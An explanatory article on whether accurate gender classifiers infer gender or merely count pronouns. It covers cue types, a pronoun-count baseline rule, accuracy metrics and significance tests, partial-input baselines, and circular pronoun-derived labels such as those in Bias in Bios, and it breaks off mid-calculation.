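# Do Accurate Gender Classifiers Infer Gender from Text or Count Pronouns?

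## Gender classifiers, the cues they read and the scores they get

A gender classifier is a program, or a prompted language model, that assigns a gender label to a text's author or to a person the text describes. Researchers use these classifiers to study how people write about women and men, and to check whether an AI system portrays them differently. Most studies use the labels "male" and "female", and some add a third for texts that don't indicate gender.

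Some classifiers score close to 100%. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on letters for applicants to an American medical residency programme. The model correctly identified the applicant's gender in 99.9% of the letters held back from training. The researchers had replaced the applicants' names with placeholders but left in "he", "she", "Mr" and "Ms". A reader could come close to that score by looking for a pronoun, without knowing how referees praise women and men. The researchers expected the result and treated it as an upper bound. It doesn't show whether the model learned anything else from the letters.

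### Authors and the people they describe

"Gender classification" can mean guessing the gender of a text's author or of the person the text describes. The two can differ, as when a woman writes a letter about a male student. In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) separated them as speaking "as" someone and speaking "about" someone, and added a third category for the gender of the person spoken to.

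In English, the gender of the person described is usually easier to classify than the writer's, because writers rarely call themselves "he" or "she" but often use these words for other people. A classifier trained by Dinan and colleagues correctly labelled about 87% of the men and 87% of the women described in Wikipedia passages. The figures fell to 74% of men and 65% of women for people writing restaurant reviews. For people making small talk in a dialogue dataset, they were 44% and 66%, barely better than chance. The researchers attributed the difference to surface forms such as "she" and "he", which help much less when the target is the author.

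Prompted language models have had the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) tested whether five models from 2024 and early 2025 could identify a speaker's gender from speeches in the European Parliament. Accuracy ranged from 60% to 65%, when always answering "male" would have scored 59%. The near-perfect scores come from labelling the gender of the person a text describes, which is the main subject here.

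### Recorded sex, gender and pronouns

A label of "female" can stand for several facts about a person. *Gender harmony* (McClure, Macumber and colleagues, 2021) proposes a model for health records that keeps these facts in separate fields. Recorded sex or gender is the entry on a particular document, such as an identity card. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or something else, and nobody else can assign it. Pronouns are the third-person words that the person wants others to use for them.

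The Common Application, a form that more than 1,000 American colleges accept, asks for legal sex, gender and pronouns in separate questions, and the answers usually but not always agree. In *Gender identity and pronouns among trans and nonbinary students entering college*, Beemyn and Goldberg (2024) counted 3,806 trans men among some 1.18 million applicants for autumn 2023. These applicants gave their legal sex as female and their gender as male, or wrote in that they were trans men. If a teacher's letter calls one of them "he" throughout, a classifier that outputs "male" is right about his gender and wrong about his legal sex. Trans men and trans women together made up under half a percent of the applicants, which Beemyn and Goldberg consider an undercount. Errors on so small a group barely change an average score, even though they all fall on the same people.

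A person's pronouns also don't always indicate their gender. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2020) gives the example of men who go by "she" when performing in drag and "he" otherwise. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect* reports that, of 12,174 transgender and nonbinary Americans aged 13 to 24 surveyed, only 32% used just "he" or just "she", while 26% combined one of these with "they" and 15% used "they" alone.

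The source of a study's labels therefore matters. The applicants in the recommendation-letter study had reported their own gender. Yang and colleagues mostly took each parliamentarian's gender from the pronouns in that person's Wikipedia article, which was separate from the speeches the models had to classify.

### Explicit cues, names and implicit cues

An explicit cue is a word that states gender by its meaning or grammar, such as "she", "Mr", "daughter" or "policewoman". *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (Bartl and Leavy, 2022) uses dictionary definitions to identify these words. Merriam-Webster defines a nun as "a woman belonging to a religious order", so "nun" is explicit. "Nurse" is not, because its meaning doesn't include being a woman, even though most nurses are women and texts mostly refer to them as "she". WordNet, a lexical database, defines a businessman as a person in business,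 so Bartl and Leavy had to add a rule for the ending "-man". Their automated procedure classified 84% of the nouns in a Wikipedia sample correctly, which suggests that a list of explicit cues can easily miss a few.

An implicit cue only correlates with gender, so it can mislead. In the recommendation letters, "delightful" and "humanitarian" pointed towards women, while "military" and "humble" pointed towards men. When Dinan and colleagues counted words in Wikipedia biographies, "presiding" and "oversee" were among the verbs most over-represented for men, and "danced" and "cooking" among those for women. Descriptions of someone's body can also be implicit cues, and *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) examines the gender that people and models attach to them.

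First names are a separate kind of cue. They signal gender by convention, some much more clearly than others. *Do They Understand Them?* (2025), a test of how models handle nonbinary pronouns, uses Alex and Taylor as unisex names, but most names are more informative. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025), a study of Japanese books, used GPT-4o mini to guess the gender of thousands of authors from their names. The model was right about 94% of the time on samples of 50 male and 50 female names from existing datasets, so a classifier can score well with no text beyond the name.

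One passage can hold every kind of cue. Cao and Daumé took a Wikipedia passage about Mrs. Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, the younger sister of Lyndon B. Johnson, who worked in the cataloguing department of the Library of Congress before her brother entered politics. "Mrs.", "sister" and "her" are explicit cues, and "Rebekah" is a first name. Cao and Daumé replaced or deleted them all, so the passage now describes M. Booth, the younger "sibling" of T. Schneider, and refers to Booth as "they". The library job remains as an implicit cue, since Cao and Daumé observe that many people who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will picture a woman. They did not try to remove implicit cues, because these can turn up anywhere in a text.

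These distinctions fit English better than many other languages. French also marks gender on nouns and adjectives (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Surface Cues*), so a French text can still indicate a person's gender after an editor has deleted the name and the obvious gender words.

### Training a classifier and prompting a model

To train a classifier, researchers collect texts with known labels and split them at random. Alexander and colleagues used 80% of their 8,992 letters for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The model converts each training letter into a list of numbers, and its final layer converts that list into a probability that the applicant is male. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the error in these probabilities. The researchers use the validation letters to choose settings such as how fast the model learns. They use the test letters only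 at the end, to compute the published score.

This procedure trains the model to use any cue that reduces the error, and a word such as "she" is enough to classify most letters. Once the error is near zero, further training does little to teach the model how referees describe women and men.

A prompted language model skips the training. In the European Parliament study, Yang and colleagues simply asked each model for a prediction of "Male" or "Female", a confidence from 1 to 5 and a reason. Another method reads the answer from the model's probabilities. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, needed to know which gender a story-writing model had given to invented workers. They showed each story to a second model, Flan-T5-XL, with a question about the main character's gender, and took the log-probability ℓ of each possible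 answer: "male", "female" and "none". They then rescaled these numbers so that they add up to 1:

P(male) = e^ℓ(male) / (e^ℓ(male) + e^ℓ(female) + e^ℓ(none))

The answer with the highest probability becomes the label. To check the method, Gadhia and colleagues ran it on 9,600 stories for which they had specified the worker's gender in advance. The label matched the specified gender in 90.5% of the stories, was the other gender in 5.5% and was "none" in 4.0%. Their question told the model to use textual cues such as names, titles and pronouns, so a high score was not meant to show that it could infer gender without them. In 15.9% of the stories, the model had no gendered pronoun to use because the worker tells the story in the first person. The author and subject are then the same character, so classifying the author's gender and classifying the subject's gender become the same task.

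### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always choosing the more common label. On a test set of 80 texts about men and 20 about women, always choosing "man" gives 80% accuracy without using any information from the texts.

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on men and the accuracy on women. The rule classifies all of the men correctly and none of the women, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the score expected from a classifier with no information about gender.

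Macro F1 takes a different route to a similar end. For each label, precision is the share of the texts given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of the texts deserving it that receive it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "man", the rule has a precision of 80/100 = 0.8 and a recall of 80/80 = 1, so F1 is 1.6/1.8 = 0.889. For "woman", F1 is 0 because the rule identifies no women. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two scores, 0.444. Alexander and colleagues put most weight on macro F1 because 69% of their letters concerned men, so a classifier could have had high accuracy while failing on the women.

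Now compare a classifier that makes mistakes in both directions but does extract something from the texts:

| | Always "man" | Imperfect classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Men labelled correctly, of 80 | 80 | 60 |
| Women labelled correctly, of 20 | 0 | 15 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 75% |
| Macro F1 | 0.444 | 0.687 |

Accuracy ranks the useless rule higher, and trained models can be almost as lopsided as that rule. Dinan and colleagues trained one classifier to guess the gender of the person spoken to. When they tested it on texts about a person, it labelled 99.7% of men and 0.5% of women correctly, an average of 50.1%. On a test set of 80 men and 20 women, those rates would give an accuracy of about 80%.

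AUC, short for "area under the curve", applies to classifiers that output a score as well as a label. It is the chance that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "man" score than a randomly chosen woman, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means every man ranks above every woman, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. The always-"man" rule gives everyone the same score, so every comparison is a tie and its AUC is 0.5. Unlike the other scores, AUC does not depend on the classifier's cutoff between "man" and "woman".

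In Yang and colleagues' results, how the models compare depends on the score used. Llama 3.2, a small open model, had an accuracy of 60.0%, one point above the majority baseline, and GPT-4o was only slightly higher at 61.0%. But Llama labelled 71% of the women as men, and its macro F1 works out at 0.539, against 0.610 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a higher accuracy than GPT-4o, at 65.2%, but a lower AUC, at 0.56 against 0.66.

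### Two readings of a near-perfect score

Class imbalance cannot explain the result on the recommendation letters, because the macro F1 was also 0.999. The model did separate the women's letters from the men's. But these scores all compare a classifier's labels or rankings with the true labels, and they don't measure which words the classifier used.

On one reading, the model finds an explicit cue and converts it into a label, much as a search for "she" would, so its score should fall towards the majority baseline on texts without explicit cues. On the other reading, the model also infers gender from the rest of the text, such as the adjectives a referee chooses or the work an applicant has done, so its score should stay above the baseline without them. Both readings predict the same correct answer for a letter full of "she". A model might also be able to infer gender but not need to while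 the pronouns are there.

Feng and colleagues studied stories and news articles written by language models. With names and gender words left in, a simple classifier recovered the main character's gender with an AUC between 0.992 and 1.000 in English, French and Chinese. They used these figures only as a positive control, to check that the classifier can find the label when the cues are present. Testing whether a classifier infers gender or counts pronouns requires texts for which the two methods would give different answers, either because the explicit cues are missing or because they contradict the rest of the text.

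## How far counting pronouns gets, and how to compare a model with it

To find texts where counting pronouns and inferring gender give different answers, a researcher must first write the counting as a rule. The rule needs no training, and a few lines of code can apply it to every text the classifier labels.

### The pronoun-count rule

The rule takes a text about one person and returns "male", "female" or no label:

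1. Convert the text to lower case and split it into words.
2. Count the masculine pronouns (he, him, his, himself) and call the total m. Count the feminine pronouns (she, her, hers, herself) and call the total f.
3. If m = f, return no label. This includes texts where both are zero.
4. If the difference between m and f is less than a chosen share of m + f, also return no label.
5. Otherwise, return the gender with the higher count.

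The word lists are those in *ROBBIE* (2023), a study of bias in language models. The threshold in step 4 comes from *Gender Bias in Wikipedia and Britannica* (2011). Reagle and Rhue needed the gender of thousands of people to compare how the two encyclopedias cover women. They set the threshold at 25%, so the more frequent gender must have at least 62.5% of the gendered pronouns. They checked the rule's guesses on about 400 biographies by hand, and all were correct. The closest case was the article on Anita Hill, which discusses Clarence Thomas at length. It had 37 feminine and 21 masculine pronouns, a difference of 28%.

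On a longer list of 18,495 people, the rule left about 7% without a label, largely because neither encyclopedia had an article about them. Reagle and Rhue then used titles such as "Countess" and first names that were at least four times as common in one gender in the American census, which included "Joseph" but not "Pat". This left only 2% of the people unlabelled.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Biographical Structure from Text* (Bamman and Smith, 2014) used the rule without a threshold and tested it on 500 random Wikipedia biographies. The rule labelled 488 people correctly and none incorrectly. The other 12 articles had no gendered pronouns. Tossing a coin for those 12 would bring the expected accuracy to 98.8%, so a score of about 99% on texts like these does not require a language model.

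### Why the majority is usually right

Each gendered pronoun works like a vote on the subject's gender. Suppose that a share p of the pronouns refer to the subject, that all the others refer to people of the other gender, and that each pronoun is independent of the rest. With an odd number n of pronouns, the rule is wrong when fewer than half refer to the subject:

P(error) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from 0 to (n − 1)/2

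Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pronouns out of n. With three pronouns and p = 0.9, the rule fails if at most one of them refers to the subject. The chance of that is 3 × 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1³ = 0.028.

| Gendered pronouns in the text | Error if 90% refer to the subject | Error if 70% refer to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.8% | 21.6% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 12.6% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

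A letter or biography of a few hundred words can easily contain 15 gendered pronouns. If nearly all of them refer to the subject, counting them should almost never give the wrong gender.

Pronouns in real text are not independent, because writers stay with one person for a while. "He sold his house and moved his family" has three masculine pronouns, but they all follow from one choice of whom to write about. If 15 pronouns come in three runs of five, each run about one person, they amount to only three independent votes, and the error at 90% rises from 0.003% to 2.8%.

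The share of pronouns that refer to the applicant also varies between texts. Suppose that share is 90% in 98% of letters, but only 30% in the other 2%, which are mostly about someone else. With 15 pronouns per letter, the rule gets about 1.9% of all letters wrong, and nearly all of these are in the small group. Longer letters don't help, because more pronouns make a wrong majority in that group more certain, and the overall error approaches 2%. The rule's errors should therefore cluster in certain kinds of text.

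### Texts on which the rule fails

These invented examples show the main kinds. The subject is the person named first.

| Text | Masculine | Feminine | Label from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg ran the clinic for thirty years. Her husband wrote novels. He sold his first at 22, and his last won him a prize. | 4 | 1 | Male (wrong) |
| Priya Nair led the team. Tom says he owes his career to her, and Ravi named his boat after her. | 3 | 2 | Male (wrong), or none with the 25% threshold |
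| James Okafor coached the winner. "She trusted herself," Okafor said, "and she never let her nerves show." | 0 | 4 | Female (wrong) |
| Sam Reed, who is nonbinary, said they would be late because their brother had lost his keys. | 1 | 0 | Male (wrong) |
| Dr Novak joined the hospital in 2011 and now directs the burns unit. | 0 | 0 | None |

The threshold helps when a text mentions several people, as in Priya Nair's case, but not when most of it is about a spouse. Adding "they" to the word list would not fix Sam Reed's case, because "they" usually refers to a group.

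A missing label should also be kept separate from a "neutral" one. When Bartl and Leavy counted gender words in dictionary definitions, they treated a tie, including zero on both sides, as a sign that the defined word was neutral. That makes sense for a word like "teacher", but Dr Novak has a gender that the text doesn't indicate.

People easily link each pronoun in the table to the right person, but language models have sometimes failed to do so. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024) tested models on a similar task in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*. They introduced a person with a pronoun, such as an accountant and "her", and asked models to fill in the pronoun in a later sentence about the same accountant. Inserting one sentence about a taxpayer with a different pronoun reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who did the task each scored 99.8%. The models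 dated from 2023 or earlier, and choosing a pronoun is a different task from classifying gender. Still, the result means that a language model can also fail on the passages that the pronoun-counting rule gets wrong, and its errors there would look much like counting.

### Surface cues in other languages

A counting rule for another language needs its own list of gendered words. In Russian, past-tense verbs agree with their subject in gender, so a man writes "я сделал" for "I did" and a woman writes "я сделала". A classifier can therefore read the author's gender from a single letter, although author gender is hard to classify in English.

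Kalabikhina, Kolotusha and Moshkin (2025), in *Medical vs. Organizational Complaints*, asked YandexGPT, a Russian language model, whether men or women wrote 4,000 negative reviews of Moscow clinics. Its accuracy was 85.5%. Telling it to look at gendered verb endings raised this to 85.7%, and adding an example of the endings lowered it to 85.4%. The researchers concluded that the model had already learned to use the endings. The instructions may also have made little difference because the reviews it got wrong had few verbs with gendered endings.

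Women wrote 74.7% of the Moscow reviews in the wider study, so always answering "female" would score about 75% if the 4,000 reviews had the same mix. The study does not report how a simple count of verb endings would do, so it is unclear whether scoring ten points above 75% required a language model. The researchers had also identified most of the reviewers' genders from names and word endings themselves. They later used YandexGPT to assign genders to the reviewers behind 12,304 American reviews. English verbs have no gendered endings, and the researchers had no recorded genders to check the results against.

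More surface cues don't always make a model more reliable. *GRUFF* (2026) repeats the pronoun-filling test in German, where other words also agree in gender with the person. Adding sentences about another person still sharply reduced accuracy, and in the vast majority of errors the model repeated that other person's pronoun.

### Four scores on the same texts

A study that reports a classifier's accuracy should put it next to three simpler scores:

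| Method | Information it can use |
|---|---|
| Majority baseline | How common each label is |
| Pronoun-count rule | The number of masculine and feminine pronouns |
| Bag-of-words model | How often each word occurs, but not the order of the words |
| Language model | Words, their order, and whatever it learned in earlier training |

A bag-of-words model learns a weight for each word from labelled texts and adds up the weights of the words in a new text. It can learn that "she" and "daughter" point to a woman, and that "delightful" does so more weakly, but it can't determine whose daughter a sentence is about.

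If the pronoun rule scores far above the majority baseline, pronouns alone can label most of the texts. If the bag-of-words model scores higher than the pronoun rule, other words help too, though these may be titles and family terms rather than subtle differences in description. Only a lead over the bag-of-words model suggests that the language model benefits from word order or wider knowledge, for example in working out which person a pronoun refers to.

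Alexander and colleagues report no score for a pronoun rule on their recommendation letters. Their model scores 99.9%, far above the 69% from always answering "male", but it may do no better than counting "he" and "she".

All four methods should also be given the same text. The model in that study read at most 512 tokens of each letter, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a fair comparison, the rule should stop counting at the same point. Otherwise, it could benefit from pronouns that weren't in the model's input, or misclassify a letter because the closing paragraph is about someone else.

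Researchers also need to decide how to handle texts that the rule leaves unlabelled. They can count these texts as errors, assign them the majority label or report them separately. When the model and the rule have close scores, this choice can change which one scores higher.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a test set has 1,000 letters. The rule is right on 985 of them, with missing labels counted as errors, and a language model is right on 990. Because both methods labelled the same letters, the results can go into one table:

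| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule right | 978 | 7 |
| Rule wrong or no label | 12 | 3 |

The model and the rule disagreed on 19 letters. The model was right on 12 of them and the rule on 7. The 978 letters that both got right and the 3 that both got wrong don't help to decide which method is better. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of sample sizes in language research, describes McNemar's test, which uses only the disagreements, as the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same items.

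If neither method were better, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), which uses the test to compare detectors of AI-written text, computes this chance exactly when there are fewer than 25 disagreements. For 19 tosses, the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 7, in either direction, is

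p = 2 × [C(19, 0) + C(19, 1) + … + C(19, 7)] / 2¹⁹ = 2 × 94,184 / 524,288 ≈ 0.36

If the two methods were equally good, differences this large would still appear in more than a third of such comparisons, so the model's extra five letters are not evidence that it is better than counting.

This calculation requires more than the two accuracies. Scores of 985 and 990 could come from as few as 5 disagreements, with the model right in all of them, or as many as 25, with the model right in 15 and the pronoun count right in 10. A study should therefore publish the labels for each text, or at least the four numbers in the table.

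A larger test set can make a small difference detectable. With 4,000 letters and the same rates, the model would win 48 disagreements and the rule 28. At 25 or more disagreements, the usual approximation is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two sides of the split. This gives 19²/76 = 4.75 and a p-value of about 0.03. The model would then be better than the rule by a statistically significant half a percentage point. That still wouldn't show how it labels the other letters.

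### The texts that the rule gets wrong

A model could correctly label the 985 letters that the rule gets right by either counting pronouns or inferring gender, so its score on the other 15 is more informative. The model got 12 of those right, or 80%.

Letters that the rule labels wrongly and letters that it leaves unlabelled need separate scores, because a model that only follows pronouns would behave differently on each. It should score close to 0% on the wrongly labelled letters, where most of the pronouns refer to someone else, and near chance on the unlabelled ones, where the pronouns favour neither gender. If the rule had mislabelled all 15 letters, getting 12 of them right would be strong evidence that the model does something other than follow the majority of pronouns. If the rule had left all 15 unlabelled, random guessing would get 7.5 right on average. Together with the 985 letters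 the rule labels correctly, that would give a score of 99.25%, slightly more than the model's 99.0%.

Fifteen letters are also too few to estimate the model's accuracy on such letters precisely. With 12 of 15 correct, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 96%. A researcher can collect more letters of this kind, or create them by deleting the pronouns from other letters.

Even a high score on these letters may come from another simple cue, such as "Ms" in the last line of Dr Novak's letter. A better test adds family terms to the rule, along with the titles and first names that Reagle and Rhue used, and then scores the model on the letters the extended rule still gets wrong.

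### Predicting the answer from half the question

The idea of testing a model against a method that ignores most of the task became widespread in 2018 through work on natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. Nobody should be able to answer reliably without the premise.

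Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of them correctly in SNLI, a large natural language inference dataset. Always choosing the most common label, known as the majority baseline, would have scored 34%. The classifier did better because of how people had written the hypotheses. When asked to contradict the premise, for example, they often used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets, in which the classifier beat the majority baseline on most of them. It recommends that future datasets come with such a score, now known as a partial-input baseline.

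Gururangan and colleagues then split the test set into "easy" examples, which their simple classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three stronger models was 86.5% accurate overall, with 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. A gender classifier can be tested the same way, by scoring it separately on the texts where the pronoun rule fails.

They also warned that hard examples can contain new shortcuts. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains mostly in the other two categories and becomes a clue again. Similarly, a classifier trained only on letters that the pronoun rule mislabels could score 100% on them by always choosing the gender of the less frequent pronoun. Such letters are useful for testing a model trained on ordinary letters, but not for training a new one.

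A simple method can also fail on data that contains a different shortcut. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) gave a hypothesis-only model one extra word, the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. For example, when the extra word was "camera", the model now correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, apparently because people in the training examples smile at cameras. Likewise, a low score from the pronoun rule does not show that a text is free of easy gender cues.

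More recent work suggests that models can succeed on partial input without relying only on shallow cues. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models the answer choices from multiple-choice tests without the questions. All scored well above chance. Their written reasoning sometimes relied on superficial cues, such as one number looking "messier" than the others, but more often used relevant knowledge or tried to work out the missing question. When models tried to guess the question on a school science test, their guesses matched the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they got wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence.

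*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, builds on this distinction. It reports a shortcut only if models can answer from the choices alone and their guess at the question doesn't match the original. A pronoun rule doesn't need this second check because it can't infer anything about a person, so any accuracy it reaches is possible without inference. A powerful language model that reads only part of a letter would be a less useful baseline, because it might infer gender from that part.

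### Whether a model that matches the rule also uses it

A model can match the pronoun rule's score without using the rule. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, make this point about language inference. They took examples that a simple model had labelled correctly and edited the context so that the correct answer changed. In one, they changed a girl walking an ox in a green field to a girl riding an ox through the Sahara, which made the hypothesis that she was riding it in a desert true instead of false.

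A model trained on the original data, which was full of shortcuts, labeled at least 75% of the edited examples correctly for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% for the other. Bag-of-words models scored 16% and 24% on the two halves of the set. The first model had learned to use the context even though it often didn't need it. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the context but don't prove that it is.

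In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found more mixed results across ten datasets. They replaced one part of each input with the same part of an unrelated example and checked whether the model changed its answer. How much models relied on shortcuts depended mainly on the dataset. As GPT-3 received more examples in its prompt, its accuracy rose but it became less sensitive to the replaced part, so higher accuracy can go together with heavier use of a shortcut.

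A model may also use several methods at once. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) studied how ten open models released by spring 2025 process the accountant-and-taxpayer task internally. They found evidence of the three processes they looked for: retrieving the pronoun that the text had linked to the person, repeating the most recent pronoun, and choosing the stereotypical pronoun for the occupation. No single process explained the models' choices, but a combination predicted between 91% and 99.5% of them. A gender classifier could likewise link pronouns to the right person in some letters and follow the most frequent pronouns in others.

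Equal scores don't show that a model and the rule use the same method, as the objection rightly says. The pattern of errors is better evidence. If a model gives the same wrong label as the rule on nearly every letter about a spouse or colleague, it probably relies on something close to a count. In the worked case, the model correctly labeled 12 of the 15 letters the rule failed on and made 7 errors that the rule did not, so it was not simply applying the rule.

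All of these comparisons need labels from a source other than the pronouns, such as the applicants' own answers. If a researcher labelled the texts by counting pronouns, the pronoun-counting rule would be right on every labelled text, and there would be no failures to test the model on.

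## Gender labels that were made from pronouns

A gender label is circular if it comes from words that the classifier can also read. Researchers often make such labels when a dataset has no record of anyone's gender, as Saran and George, in *Bias Aware AI*, did for newspaper obituaries. Suppose a researcher counts the pronouns in 10,000 biographies, labels each one "male" or "female", and trains a language model that then agrees with 99.9% of her labels. A short argument shows why this score is no evidence of inference:

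1. The researcher computed every label from the pronouns in the text.
2. The classifier can read the same pronouns.
3. A classifier can therefore score 100% by repeating her calculation.
4. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the classifier does anything more.

The conclusion holds if the first two statements are true, but they aren't true of every dataset with pronoun labels.

Some researchers count pronouns in more text than the classifier sees. *Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language* (2019) labels reviews of professors by the pronouns in all the reviews of the same professor, so a review with no pronouns still gets a label, which counting the pronouns in that review could not reproduce. Dinan and colleagues counted "he", "she" and "they" across a whole Wikipedia page and gave every paragraph the page's label. A paragraph about a woman's father could then contain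 many uses of "he" and still be labeled "female". This may be one reason their Wikipedia classifier classified only about 88% of the men and women correctly when no words were removed.

Dinan and colleagues masked names and a list of gendered words, including pronouns, then trained a new classifier. It was still right for 82% of the men and 83% of the women. It couldn't have done this by repeating the pronoun count used to make the labels, although the list may have missed other explicit cues.

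Crowdworkers rewrote lines of dialogue to be clearly about a man or a woman, to create a test set whose labels did not depend on counting pronouns. A classifier trained to label the gender of the person described was right on 64% of the lines about men and 77% of those about women. The lower scores aren't necessarily due to circular labels, because dialogue differs from encyclopedia text in many ways.

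A circular score can still help test whether a pipeline works. If a classifier scores 70% when counting pronouns would score 100%, the pipeline probably has a fault, such as labels attached to the wrong texts or software that cuts each text off before the first pronoun. Feng and colleagues used their near-perfect scores on unedited stories for a similar check.

### The construction of Bias in Bios

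In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) assembled 397,340 online biographies to test whether classifiers that predict people's occupations work equally well for women and men. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation, as in their invented example "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse". They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406), and removed duplicates. Half of the biographies have 72 tokens or fewer. The first sentence names the occupation, so the classifiers had to predict it from the rest.

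The web pages had no gender field, so the researchers took each person's gender from the pronouns. Microsoft, which hosts the code for rebuilding the dataset, describes the field as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns". A classifier that reads the pronouns the same way would score 100% on the full biographies.

De-Arteaga and colleagues also made a scrubbed version of each biography by deleting the person's first name and 11 words: "he", "she", "her", "his", "him", "hers", "himself", "herself", "mr", "mrs" and "ms". They left in words such as "husband", "mother" and "woman".

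### How well pronouns record gender

Pronouns may be a good record of how people identify, which is one objection to calling these labels circular. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the gender in their dataset as "(likely) self-identified", because people usually write their own online biographies or have someone who knows them do it. They add that they can't be sure who wrote each one, and that a binary label erases people who don't fit it.

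Labels made from pronouns seem to be right for most people with public biographies. *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios* (2021) found that the most common pronouns on a page matched the person's gender in Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia, in 98.0% of cases. But Wikidata's gender entries are not self-reported either, and the paper found nonbinary people whose entries gave a binary gender, so a pronoun label can match Wikidata and still be wrong.

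Pronouns are weaker evidence of gender for transgender and nonbinary people. In the Gender Census (2024), a volunteer survey of 48,645 people who don't fit a strict division into men and women, 42.0% included "he" among their pronouns and 36.0% included "she", so a pronoun count would label many of them as men or women. Other people may also use the wrong pronouns for them. Only 46% of the transgender and nonbinary young people surveyed by The Trevor Project said that at least "a lot" of the people in their lives respected their pronouns. Pronouns are therefore better evidence in a biography written by its subject than in one written by a stranger.

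Even a correct label can be circular, however. Whether "female" is true of a person is a separate question from whether the classifier could copy the label from the text. Let q be the share of pronoun labels that match people's own answers, and let a be the share of pronoun labels that the classifier reproduces. With two possible labels, the classifier's accuracy against people's own answers lies between

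a + q − 1 and 1 − |a − q|

Suppose q is 98%. A classifier that reproduces every pronoun label is then correct for 98% of people and makes the same mistakes as the count. If it reproduces 99% of the labels, it is correct for between 97% and 99% of people. A classifier that always gave the person's own answer would score 98% against the pronoun labels, while a simple count would score 100%. Near the top of the scale, a higher score on circular labels can therefore mean that a classifier copies more of the count's mistakes.

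### Predicting gender from scrubbed biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues then tested how much information about gender remained after scrubbing. A classifier might do well by learning that most nurses in the data are women, so they balanced the training set by occupation and gender. They dropped the occupations with too few women or men and took 1,000 biographies of each gender from each of the other 21, for a total of 42,000. They balanced the test set in the same way, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

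With pronouns and first names removed from the biographies, a bag-of-words model predicted the gender label with 65.5% accuracy, and a neural network reached 68.2%. The labels had been made from pronouns, so removing the pronouns kept the test from being circular. The remaining text therefore contained information about gender, but much less than the pronouns did, since counting pronouns in the full text would have matched every label.

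Some of the remaining information was obvious. The network assigns each word an attention weight, which is roughly how much the word contributes to its summary of the text. The words with the highest total weights were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". "Mother" can directly indicate the subject's gender, and "husband" usually points to a woman. "Women" may instead refer to someone's work, for example in women's health. Attention weights don't measure how much accuracy each word adds, so it is unclear how far the score would have fallen if the researchers had deleted these words too.

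The classifiers were also small by current standards, so a larger model might score above 68.2% on these texts. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the remaining differences could come from how women and men present themselves, or from their specialisms within an occupation.

### Occupation gaps and the swap test

The main use of the gender labels was to compare how often the occupation classifiers recognised women and men in the same job. With the full text, the bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set, but they made up a smaller share of those it recognised:

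(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 0.116, or 11.6%

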